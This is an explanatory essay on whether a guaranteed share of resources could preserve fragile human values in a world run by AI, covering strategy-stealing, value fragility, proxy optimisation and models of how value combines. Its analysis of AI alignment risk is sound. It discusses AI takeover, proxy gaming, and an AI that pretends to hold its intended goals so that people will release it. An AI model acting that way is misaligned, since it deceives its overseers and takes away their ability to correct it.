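# Whether a guaranteed minority share can protect fragile human values among powerful AI systems

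## What a guaranteed share is and what it leaves unprotected

A guaranteed minority share is a possible settlement between people and powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in which the AI systems direct most of the world's resources and people permanently keep a fixed portion for human values. The idea comes from a discussion among philosophers and AI researchers about what could happen once AI systems outperform people at nearly every kind of work, including running companies and governments. Writers in that discussion usually distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which a single dominant system controls the future, from a multipolar outcome, in which many agents with different values shape it and none controls everything.

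If a single AI system dominates, nearly everything depends on its values. If those values are bad by human standards, nobody else has the means to do anything different. A multipolar outcome leaves room for compromise, which could give humans a lot even if their share looks tiny.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than biological humans can. Humans could receive everything, the digital minds could receive everything, or the digital minds could receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an ordinary human might rate the split at 90% or more of the value of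 humans owning everything, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is today. The 90% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it assumes that the human portion is spent on things people want.

Stronger parties might accept such a deal because compromise can benefit both sides. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with differing values may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of winning all the resources and otherwise gets nothing. A guaranteed 1% of the resources is worth at least as much to it as that gamble, and more if fighting would destroy resources or if the first resources it gets matter most. The stronger side also keeps the resources it would have used in the fight and removes a small risk of losing everything. Forethought's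 *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies similar reasoning to moral disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power will come to agree on what makes the future good, and they think partial agreement combined with trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the arrangement stable when intelligent machines outnumber and outpace the people it protects. Even if somebody solves that problem, it is not obvious what the owners of the share will have gained.

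### The strategy-stealing assumption

Much of the optimism about proportional shares comes from an argument about flexible influence, which means resources or power that the holder can decide how to use later. Money is a familiar example. A person who does not yet know what she wants from the next thirty years can still save, and the savings will serve most plans she might choose.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) made this notion central to a claim about competition with unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because the AI may already know what it is aiming at, while the humans may still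 be working that out. They need a version of the AI's plan that leaves the final choice with them. In the discussion below the post, Christiano contrasts a narrow instruction, such as starting a car company because car companies are profitable, with a request to acquire influence that the user can later turn to whatever he wants.

The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric two-player games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then adopt that strategy. Christiano's situation is looser, because many parties act at once and there is no simple win or loss. The mathematics behind it comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

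Taylor models the contest for resources as a game in which each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of the total. The shares depend on the players' actions and possibly on X, an unknown fact about the world. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, so no player has a built-in advantage.

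Now let humans hold 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI 1%. In the model the AI is one player out of 100, and the humans are the other 99. The argument runs as follows:

- The AI picks its action from some probability distribution, π. It may play one action every time or mix several.
- The humans divide into 99 groups, each the size of the AI. Every group draws its own action from π, independently of the rest.
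- All 100 players now behave in the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share, whatever X turns out to be.
- The shares add up to 1. Each player therefore expects 1/100, which leaves the AI with 1% and the humans with 99%.

In the general theorem, k is any whole number greater than 1, and a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares if it knows how the others will play. In the example, k = 100. The proof doesn't require the humans to forecast X well, because they copy a party whose choices already reflect whatever it knows.

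Copying is also the least realistic part of the model. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so an agent would have to copy a general method for turning circumstances into a plan. She leaves open how anyone could infer such a method from another agent's behaviour. The theorem also guarantees no more than proportionality. A reader showed in the comments that some symmetric games limit a coalition of just under two thirds of the players to half of the total.

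### When humans hold the 1%

The symmetry argument does not extend to a guaranteed minority share, because the holders of that share are outnumbered. Taylor also proved that, for any small number ε, there is a symmetric game in which every majority coalition can take at least 1 − ε of the expected shares.

In her construction, each player names one of many possible actions, and the players who name the most popular action divide everything equally. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, a coalition of AI systems controls 99 players, and humans control one. The coalition picks an action at random, and all 99 of its players name it. The human player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the same action, and even then receives only one hundredth of the total. The expected human share is therefore 1 in 100,000, although humans control 1 in 100 players. Knowing this method does not help the human player,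 because the coalition makes its random choice in private.

Not every game is like this one. If the 99 other players act separately, a human player who copies the method of one of them can expect the same share as that player. Copying may no longer secure that share when the majority coordinates against the minority. Taylor concludes that a coalition without a majority has no general way to guarantee itself more than a negligible share.

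So a group that starts with 1% cannot rely on its own strategy to keep its share. The share has to rest on something else, such as law, a binding agreement or the goodwill of the stronger parties. The guarantee therefore has to be assumed, which is a large assumption, but it addresses a worry that Christiano has raised elsewhere. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* quotes him as expecting that AI will probably increase humans' absolute wealth, much as a rising China makes Americans better off so long as there is no conflict. He worries that people also care about their fraction of influence over the future, which could shrink while they grow richer. A guaranteed share fixes their fraction of resources, but whether it also fixes their fraction of influence depends on what happens inside the share.

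### Barnett's selfish individual

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and its economic effects, has made a case for optimism that doesn't rely on a theorem. He asks the reader to picture an entirely selfish person. Everyone else on Earth combined is millions or billions of times more powerful than this person and has very different values. Naively, one would predict that the rest of the world would use its power to easily take everything this person has for its own ends, which would be a very bad outcome by their values.

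It does not usually happen. Laws, moral norms and respect for fellow human beings leave the selfish person some autonomy and a tiny fraction of the world's resources, which let him live well by his own values even if the rest of the world does not share them. Barnett thinks this kind of multipolarity avoids the worry about value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values is worth little by the right ones. He hopes that AI systems with alien values, even if collectively billions of times more powerful than humans, would likewise leave people alone, with enough resources for an acceptable outcome.

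The example works well against anyone who infers "will take everything" from "far more powerful". It shows less about how well the owner of a small share fares afterwards, because the selfish person knows roughly what he enjoys and spends his money himself, mostly on goods that he can inspect or return. He also soon has first-hand evidence of whether a purchase was worth it. People who owned even a hundredth of a percent of an AI-run economy could hardly manage their share this way. They would need a steward, an AI system that manages the share on their behalf. They might also want things that no single person can check by looking, such as decent treatment for the inhabitants of a distant settlement a thousand years from now.

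Barnett also sets a modest standard, a pretty good or "OK" outcome, and a selfish person's wants may take few resources to satisfy. Someone who cares about the total good the share does has more to lose if it is managed poorly.

### Title, direction and realised value

The phrase "humans keep a share" covers three separate questions: who has title to the share, who has direction of it, and whether it produces the value the owner wanted, which is its realised value. Suppose a woman inherits a farm in a country where she has never lived, and she wants the land to stay a habitat for birds. The deed gives her title, but a local manager decides what to plant and whom to hire, so the manager has direction. Realised value depends on whether the land stays a habitat for birds. Her title can be perfect while the manager ignores her letters. Even if she directs every detail herself, she can still lose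 the birds if somebody misleads her about what they need.

The debate over Christiano's post centered on a similar gap. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, noted in the comments that people were using one name for two claims. The narrow claim is that humans can capture as much flexible influence as a comparable AI. The stronger claim adds that, given what the universe and human values are like, holding this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that he and Christiano had both shifted between the two. Taylor's proof bears only on the narrow claim. It concerns how large a share each player ends up with, and has no term for what anyone does with a share or whether the result is good.

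The usual standard for judging how much value is realised is values on reflection, meaning what a person or group would endorse after informed, unmanipulated thought. Present wishes are a poor substitute because people change their minds when they learn more, and a clever adviser can manipulate what they want. Christiano calls much the same idea "preferences-on-reflection". He regards the outcome of some idealised process of reflection as the best available guide to what a person actually wants, though he accepts that it could fail. For example, the reflecting self might turn out to be selfish and opposed to the values of the person who began.

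A share also has many owners, and their values may not converge as they reflect. The Forethought essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people have done very little moral reflection so far, so present agreement about health or wealth is weak evidence of later agreement. The phrase "human values" is therefore a simplification, since the share may have to serve several sets of values that different owners would endorse on reflection.

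From here on, this report assumes that ownership of the share is secure, meaning that no AI system seizes it and no court or parliament cancels it. How the share is directed and how much value it actually yields remain open questions.

### Diversion and distortion

Things can go wrong inside the share in two ways. The first is diversion, in which part of the resources goes to something else while the rest still serves its purpose. Suppose a charity spends £10 million a year on school meals for hungry children. If its treasurer steals a tenth of the money, the other £9 million still buys meals.

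Now suppose that nobody steals anything, but the trustees change the charity's mission to serving as many meals as possible. To do this, the staff cut portions, stop serving remote villages and count a biscuit as a meal. This is distortion of the purpose itself, and all £10 million now serves a slightly wrong goal. An auditor who checks only whether the money was spent on the mission would catch theft but miss this change.

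The loss from diversion is fairly predictable. If a tenth of a 1% share is diverted, the owners still have 0.9% of the world's resources working for them, though losing nine tenths could be ruinous. The loss from distortion is much harder to bound. The owners formally keep the full 1%, but by the values they would hold on reflection, it could be worth anything from nearly all they hoped for to almost nothing. That depends on the size of the error, how hard the steward optimises for the mistaken goal and how fragile the owners' values are. The measure that matters here is fidelity, which is how closely the use of the share matches what its owners would endorse on reflection.

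Fidelity could fall in four ways even if the owners' title to the share stays intact. Stewards may serve the owners unfaithfully, other parties may manipulate the owners, the culture inside the share may drift, or the share may come to depend on outside systems, meaning the AI systems and AI-run institutions that control everything beyond it.

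## What it means for values to be fragile

The more fragile the values of a share's owners are, the more the owners lose to distortion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay that relies on most of his earlier blog posts. He argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something with a detailed and reliable copy of human morals. In his view, the copy must include the standards people use to revise their morals, because otherwise nothing would steer later changes towards improvement.

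Yudkowsky does not insist that the future look human. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods nobody today can imagine, but he thinks such a future would come about only if somebody valued it and worked for it.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a set of imagined minds that have nearly all of human values but lack one part. One lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

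Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not ever get bored. His reason comes from the trade-off between trying new options and using the best one found so far. Someone who starts a job in a new town might try twenty places for lunch. If she cares only about the quality of the food, she should then eat at the best one every day. Most goals require only enough exploration to find a good option. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of our evolution that other minds have no reason to share.

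He does not claim that every possible omission would ruin the future, only that several would.

### Fragility and convergence

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, states the claim more precisely. He considers two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly. Values are fragile if, by default, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values would be worth quite little by the other's. This definition covers two people as well as a person and an AI, and if the difference between the agents is symmetric, each would see little value in a future optimised for the other. Carlsmith also gives a version without reflection, because an AI that pursues paperclips would be a problem even if it would have preferred staples after more thought.

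He distinguishes fragility from the question of whether similar minds converge. Two friends with slightly different temperaments and convictions might think for a very long time and arrive at the same values, in which case fragility would do no harm between them, however severe it was. They might also end up with somewhat different values and still like each other's ideal futures, which would mean that their values were not fragile. But if their values still differ after reflection and are also fragile, each should expect to find little worth having in a future the other had perfected.

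If values are fragile, differences between humans matter for a share with many human owners. Carlsmith points out that people disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness inside a simulation. If they still held those views on reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard their ideal future as nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think in similar ways. Yet at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would settle for an empty one.

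An argument for fragility that makes no exception for humans therefore counts against many human value systems as well as those of AIs. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would treat one another far better than a paperclip maximiser would. But someone who believes that differences between human values are harmless needs to explain why similar differences in an AI's values would be fatal.

### Why strong optimisation matters

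The woman who inherited a farm wants it to be a good habitat for birds. Suppose her manager judges his work by the number of birds on the land. If he keeps to the usual ways of running a farm, the count is a decent guide, because thicker hedges and less spraying raise it and also improve the habitat. But if he may do anything to raise the count, he will probably build a shed and fill it with battery hens, which would not improve the habitat.

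The bird count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Writers on AI use the name "extremal Goodhart" for the version in which the trouble comes from searching very hard. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

- Within a limited range of options, a slightly wrong goal and the right one go together.
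- Strong optimisation searches a far larger range of options.
- In that larger range the connection between the two goals breaks down.
- An outcome that is best by the wrong goal is then no better by the right one than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, and that someone needs to explain when and why the connection breaks. It certainly breaks for the bird count, but it need not break for a cook who slightly overrates salt. With every ingredient in the world and unlimited time, she will make an excellent soup that is a little too salty.

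Moral views may behave more like the bird count. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Religious and secular systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, partly because their founders fitted them to the same everyday cases. That agreement is little guide to where each system would lead if somebody followed it to its conclusion.

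In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill see the same pattern in theories of well-being. They compare the view that only conscious experience matters with the view that knowledge, friendship and beauty are also good in themselves. Today, both views support giving people money, education and health care. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might fill the world with creatures in permanent bliss that know nothing and have no friends. This could be close to ideal on the first view, but might lose almost everything of value on the second.

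It's an open question how hard somebody has to optimise before such differences matter. Even weak optimisation for paperclips produces little that people want, but paperclips are a long way from human values. Carlsmith thinks a better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. It might behave almost exactly as its makers intended over a limited range of tasks, but it's much less clear what would happen if it searched through every action open to a civilisation.

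### The omitted-attributes theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about proxies that leave out something a person values. In the model, the person can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world, s, has L attributes, and the person's utility, U, rises with each. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

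Their first theorem is that if the robot's work settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This is not necessarily a disaster, because the floor might be comfortable.

The second theorem gives conditions for a disaster. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's true utility to that level or below if two conditions hold:

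- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact, meaning that it is closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low it must be depends on u, on the proxy and on the other floors.

If the robot's progress on the proxy is uneven, true utility may recover now and then, but it keeps falling below u. Compactness is also necessary for such a guarantee. Without it, the robot could push some incomplete proxy to its limit while true utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

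Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of their four scores. The squares of the scores can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

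Suppose the site begins with diversity and well-being at 7 each and revenue and engagement at 1 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts effort towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits, are at zero. Anyone who looked only at the early results would have thought the proxy was working well.

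The final loss is modest. The system ignored half of what the designer cared about and still achieved about 70% of the best possible total. The loss is limited because the scores stop at zero, as negative scores would also use up the budget once squared. Unlimited losses require something that can keep getting worse while freeing resources for other uses. Suffering might be like that if cruelty takes few resources and nobody has told the steward to avoid it, but variety probably isn't, because it can't fall below zero.

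The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues the same proxy forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person does better if the robot can keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. She can also gain by revising the proxy at regular intervals to name whatever she currently cares about most, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than she can respond. An incomplete description of human values is therefore much more dangerous if it is permanent than if people can revise it.

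### Adding and multiplying

How fragile value is depends largely on how its parts combine. Suppose the value of a future has ten components, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. A steward might score 0.95 on all ten, or 0.95 on nine and 0 on the tenth. The table shows the value of each outcome if we average the scores and if we multiply them.

| Scores | Average | Product |
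|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.60 |
| Nine at 0.95 and one at 0 | about 0.86 | 0 |

The missing component reduces total value by less than a tenth if value is an average, but eliminates it if value is a product, as in Yudkowsky's examples. Small errors in a product also compound, here to a loss of 40%. With a hundred components at 95% each, the product would be below 0.01.

Moorhouse and MacAskill favour something like the product. In *Better Futures* they describe a life that is wonderful except for severe depression or chronic pain, and suggest it may be closer to a typical life than to the best lives. They think societies may work the same way, so a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

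In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 for any N, but the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. They also give an example with six scores, where five are between 0.87 and 0.99 and the other is 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

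These results depend on the assumption that no component of value can make up for the loss of another, which is plausible for some components. If nobody is conscious, it's hard to see what freedom or variety would be worth, so consciousness looks like a multiplier. Music seems different, because a world without it would be poorer but few people would call it worthless. A mixed model, in which a few essentials multiply the sum of many other goods, fits these judgements better than a pure product does, and it also fits Yudkowsky's statement that only some omissions are fatal.

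Two further assumptions in the toy model lower its results. First, it treats the factors as independent, although a society that takes care over one moral question will probably take care over others. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high. Second, the number of factors is partly arbitrary. Friendship and love could count as one component or two, and the choice changes the result because the model multiplies imperfect scores.

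Moorhouse and MacAskill also use "low value" in a special sense, comparing each future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. On their scale, a future worth 0.4 is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. They accept that such a future could still be wonderful by today's standards. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects a future whose loss nobody would mourn. An owner who would be satisfied with Barnett's "OK" outcome has much more to fear from the future Yudkowsky expects than from one that only falls short of the best feasible future.

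### Small errors and missing parts

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that losing a whole component of value could be terrible but doubts that we can infer much from this about small errors. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is not resilient to having one of its parts set to zero. That is an odd thing to call fragility, since a vase that survives knocks but not a sledgehammer isn't especially fragile.

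Grace also questions whether human values are a single exact target. People would probably still differ somewhat in their values after a great deal of reflection, and the same person might reach different values depending on accidents along the way. Human values would then cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge of the future. Grace concludes that it isn't enough to show that AI values will be imperfect. Someone has to show that they will be too far from human values, and nobody knows how large a difference that would be.

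This reply is weaker if fragility also holds between people. A future run by another human might then be poor by your standards, so an AI that did no worse would be little comfort. Grace concedes that the loss could be huge if a future shaped by your own values would be vastly better than one shaped by someone else's. She thinks that anyone who believes this has more general problems to worry about than AI.

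She adds that she cannot describe a small difference in values that would be catastrophic. She questions whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI had a slightly different idea of justice, or cared a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than humans do.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a constructed example close to what she asks for. An agent can reach an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards its real goal. Moving on to the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time, say 1,000 steps, in an ordinary state. Now suppose the designer makes a small mistake and also gives the agent M/20 for every step it spends at the intermediate state. Staying there earns an average of M/20 per step indefinitely, while moving on earns an average of only about M/1,000. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore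 stay and never reach the goal.

The agent's values here include everything they should, but they also give a little weight to a means as though it were an end. A steward with the same flaw might place a small value on the size of the fund, and so save the owners' share forever without spending it on anything they wanted. The example proves that a slight error can ruin the result. It doesn't show how often training produces such errors, and it depends on an agent that maximises its average reward over a very long period.

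### Sensitive to what?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people often talk past each other when they ask whether value is fragile. In a response to an earlier essay by Grace, he proposed treating fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome of a given situation becomes, by human standards, when the motives of the important actors change slightly. The answer depends on which changes one considers and on how one assumes events unfold afterwards.

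People who agree about human values can still disagree about whether those values are fragile, because they expect different kinds of AI systems. The same flawed picture of human values could be disastrous in a system that searches without restraint for the outcome that scores highest on that picture, but barely noticeable in one that chooses among ordinary actions that score fairly well. Someone who expects a single unrestrained maximiser will therefore call value fragile, while someone who expects many limited systems under constant correction may say it is not.

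Turner also found a missing step in the original thesis. It's almost a truism that a future nobody steers by human values will not be optimised for them, but concluding that it will contain almost nothing of worth requires another premise. The simplest, he suggests, is that a world people would consider decent takes up resources that most other goals would use differently. A guaranteed share weakens this premise for the resources it covers.

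John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the difficulty lies in defining "slightly". Two goals that seem similar to people can be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. He would ask under which measures of distance human values are fragile. The right measure depends on the scenario. If one AI rises very quickly, the measure might be whatever that AI treats as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close because they earn the same profit, even if one is far worse for the people living in it.

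In his exchange with Turner, Wentworth offered a toy model. Let w* be the state of the world that is best by human values, u. Near w*, the value of another state w is approximately

u(w) ≈ u(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how value curves around the best state. Its eigenvalues show how steeply value falls in different directions. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and the eigenvalues are −0.02 in one direction and −100 in another. A move of 0.1 in the first direction costs 0.0001, which nobody would notice. A move of the same size in the second costs 0.5, or half of everything. If an AI can change the world only in directions people hardly care about, its errors cost little. If it can also move the world in the steep directions, the same amount of error may be ruinous.

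Both Grace's intuition and Yudkowsky's fit this picture. At a smooth peak, small errors do very little harm, and halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter, which is why the cook's soup is fine. But the formula holds only near the best state, and a slightly wrong goal may have its peak somewhere else entirely. In the example of the agent that never leaves the intermediate state, a small change in the reward replaces the best plan with a completely different one. Wentworth himself said the toy model has a very long list of problems.

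### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

How small the errors will be depends partly on machine learning. Grace compares human values with human faces, which one could also call fragile by Yudkowsky's reasoning, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, the kind a person makes when writing down human values from memory. The worry made more sense in 2009, when writing values down seemed closer to the plan. She suspects that a modern system could learn her values well enough to act on them better than she does.

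Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that he would be impressed when the most face-like image possible looked human. He was distinguishing between recognising a face and producing whatever scores highest as a face. The pictures Grace used came from two networks trained together, one that generates images and one that rates how real they look. A search for the image that the second network rates highest could well turn up something grotesque, because the search would exploit quirks in how that network rates images.

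Grace's defenders answered that image generators don't work that way, because they produce samples that resemble their training data. Even the face a generator rates as most typical is an ordinary one. Critics objected that someone who wants an outstanding essay rather than a typical one needs a standard of quality that still works under a powerful search for loopholes. They thought building such a standard was much harder than learning what ordinary examples look like.

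Both sides have a point, and which point matters more for a share depends on how the steward works. A steward that imitates a decent human trustee is like the image generator, so Grace's comparison is encouraging, though the steward may do no better than the trustee would. The owners might prefer a steward that searches for the best possible use of the share, and then Soares's objection applies in full.

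Like Grace, many of her critics accept that a powerful AI will learn what people value, but they doubt that it will care. A fraudster who knows what his victim values is more dangerous because of it. Grace allows for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals so that people will release it. Its actual values could be almost anything, however well it understood ours. Whether real systems keep to the goals people give them is a separate question about stewards.

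Good pictures of faces are indirect evidence about values, because nobody can look up the values a person would hold on reflection the way anyone can see whether a face has a nose. If a language model predicts people's answers to moral questions, that shows it represents their present opinions. It could do this very well and still go wrong on questions that nobody has yet had reason to ask, such as how to treat a billion copies of the same digital person.

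Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) is partly a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith agrees that even minor flaws could matter in an AI that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. But he argues that people don't need to build such systems, and he is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AI of intermediate ability. The owners of a share would have to decide how far to follow this advice. A steward that used its own judgement to plan the use of their resources over centuries would be close to the kind of system Carlsmith says people don't need. A corrigible steward, which accepts correction from the people it serves, would give them a chance to notice a mistake before it affected everything they owned.

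## What holding a share changes when values are fragile

Yudkowsky's examples each describe a future shaped by a single set of values. Many people feel that slight differences in values would matter less if power stayed divided among many agents. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. He examines it using a claim he calls multipolar value fragility. The claim concerns an agent, A, and many other agents whose values on reflection all differ at least slightly from A's. If the others optimise the future intensely for their own values, then by default A should expect that future to be worth very little by A's values.

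Multipolar value fragility assumes that neither A nor anyone else with exactly A's values has any power. The owners of a guaranteed share do have some power, so even if the claim is entirely true, they can use it to predict what happens in the other 99% of the world but not what happens inside their share.

Carlsmith describes two ways someone might defend the claim. First, sophisticated agents might strike so many bargains that they end up behaving like one agent with a blend of all their goals, in which case ordinary fragility applies to the blend. He regards this as an empirical prediction that needs its own evidence. Second, the agents might divide up the universe, with each optimising its own portion as hard as it can. If A sees no value in a universe of paperclips, adding agents that want staples and thumbtacks won't help, because A sees no value in those either. Carlsmith also questions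 whether a lasting balance of power would really lead to such a division.

If A holds one of the portions, the staple-maker can do what it likes elsewhere without spoiling anything in A's portion. But that portion may end up no better than the others if A's own steward pursues a slightly wrong goal. Without a share, A has to hope that some powerful agent has A's exact values, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely however many agents there are. He responds the same way to the hope that AI systems will care about many different things, since these may not include what A cares about. With a share, A needs one faithful steward and may have some say in choosing it.

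A share does less for owners who care about what happens everywhere. Carlsmith points out that someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks, because nothing in it suffers. But if outsiders filled the other 99% with suffering minds, a peaceful 1% would be little comfort to this person.

### Whether many agents make values less fragile

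Rivals might protect fragile values by preventing extreme optimisation. Perhaps the danger lies in an agent going from 90% of what it could possibly achieve to 99.9999%, and rivals stop it from getting past 90%. Carlsmith considers this idea but can't find a convincing example. The most an agent can achieve depends on its options, and rivals only change those options. If rivals block half of a paperclip-maker's plans, it will choose whichever remaining plan makes the most paperclips, and there is no reason to expect the remaining plans to contain more friendship or music. Rivals could help by blocking the plans that people find worst, but only if they already cared about the same things as people.

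Carlsmith also discusses the hope that agents might argue, trade and compete instead of keeping to separate portions, and that this might produce something healthier than any of them would have planned. He asks why the result should be better by the standards of someone who took no part in it. Still, he thinks the idea deserves more work, because a theory built around separate rational agents could leave out collective intelligence or the kind of interaction found in ecosystems.

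A reader who replied to him argued that values are somewhat fragile and that having many agents gives the future more chances to go well. On this view, if one mind is in charge and its values are a bit off, nothing outside it can correct them. In a group, everyone wants the others to be considerate, so they reward those who are and penalise those who aren't. Many minds are also less likely than one to overlook something important.

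The pressure to be considerate probably does more to protect people who have something to offer. A shopkeeper is polite to customers partly because they can take their money elsewhere, so someone with no money has less influence over him. The owners of a share would have resources to offer or withhold, so they could expect better treatment than people who own nothing, as long as the outsiders want those resources.

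The same reader suspected that people think of writing down a precise goal when they imagine a single ruler, but of setting up a process and letting the outcome emerge when they imagine many agents. Similarly, a town could fix the menu for every meal over the next century, or it could let people open restaurants. The menu would have to be right in every detail, while restaurants could adjust to what people order. But restaurants adjust to the customers who pay. If AI systems did most of the paying, the town might end up with very little that people wanted to eat, even if it never adopted a mistaken goal.

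Another reader proposed that agents could value one another's autonomy. Each would want the others to run their own parts of the future and might even help defend those parts. Agents could optimise hard for one another's independence. Such values would not be fragile in the usual way, because a future perfected for one agent would leave room for the rest. The reader was unsure whether most agents would still respect autonomy after reflecting on it.

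Respect for autonomy is a good reason for outsiders to leave a share alone, but the guarantee already assumes that they do. This respect adds less protection against mistakes made within the share, because outsiders who stay out are also unlikely to find out if whoever manages it for the holder is ruining it.

### What a 1% share is worth

The value of a share depends partly on how much its owners gain from additional resources. Let s be the fraction of the world's resources they hold, and measure value on a scale where 100% is the best they could achieve with all the world's resources. If they want as many flourishing lives as possible, value may equal s. If they mostly want good lives for a limited population, the first resources will matter far more than later ones. A simple formula for this is s/(s + 0.001), which gives a value of 50% when they hold 0.1% of the resources.

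Tomasik describes a rarer kind of agent, which gets increasing returns from resources. It thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the available matter to a guaranteed half. The table compares these cases.

| Value of a share s | With a 1% share | After half is diverted | After distortion removes an essential component |
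|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| s/(s + 0.001) | about 91% | about 83% | 0 |
| s² | 0.01% | 0.0025% | 0 |

The owners in the last row would value a 1% chance of owning everything a hundred times as much as a guaranteed share. The owners in the middle row would prefer the guarantee, which is worth about ninety times as much to them as that gamble.

The final column relies on the product model of value, in which the whole share is worth nothing if one essential component is missing. Suppose a smaller distortion reduces the quality of everything in the share to 0.6, roughly the result of getting each of ten essential components 95% right. Owners with linear values then have 0.6% instead of 1%, just as if someone had stolen 40% of their share. Owners with diminishing returns fall from about 91% to 55%, and a thief would have to take 88% of their share to do that much damage. People who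 can live well on a small share therefore have much more to fear from distortion than from diversion.

Owners can reduce the risk of losing the share's entire value by dividing it among several stewards. Suppose each steward has a 10% chance of making everything it manages worthless. With one steward managing the whole 1%, owners with diminishing returns can expect about 82% of what they could want. With ten stewards who each manage a tenth of the share and fail independently, they can expect about 90%. Owners with linear values can expect 0.9% either way. The benefit would shrink if the stewards had similar training, because they would be likely to make the same mistakes.

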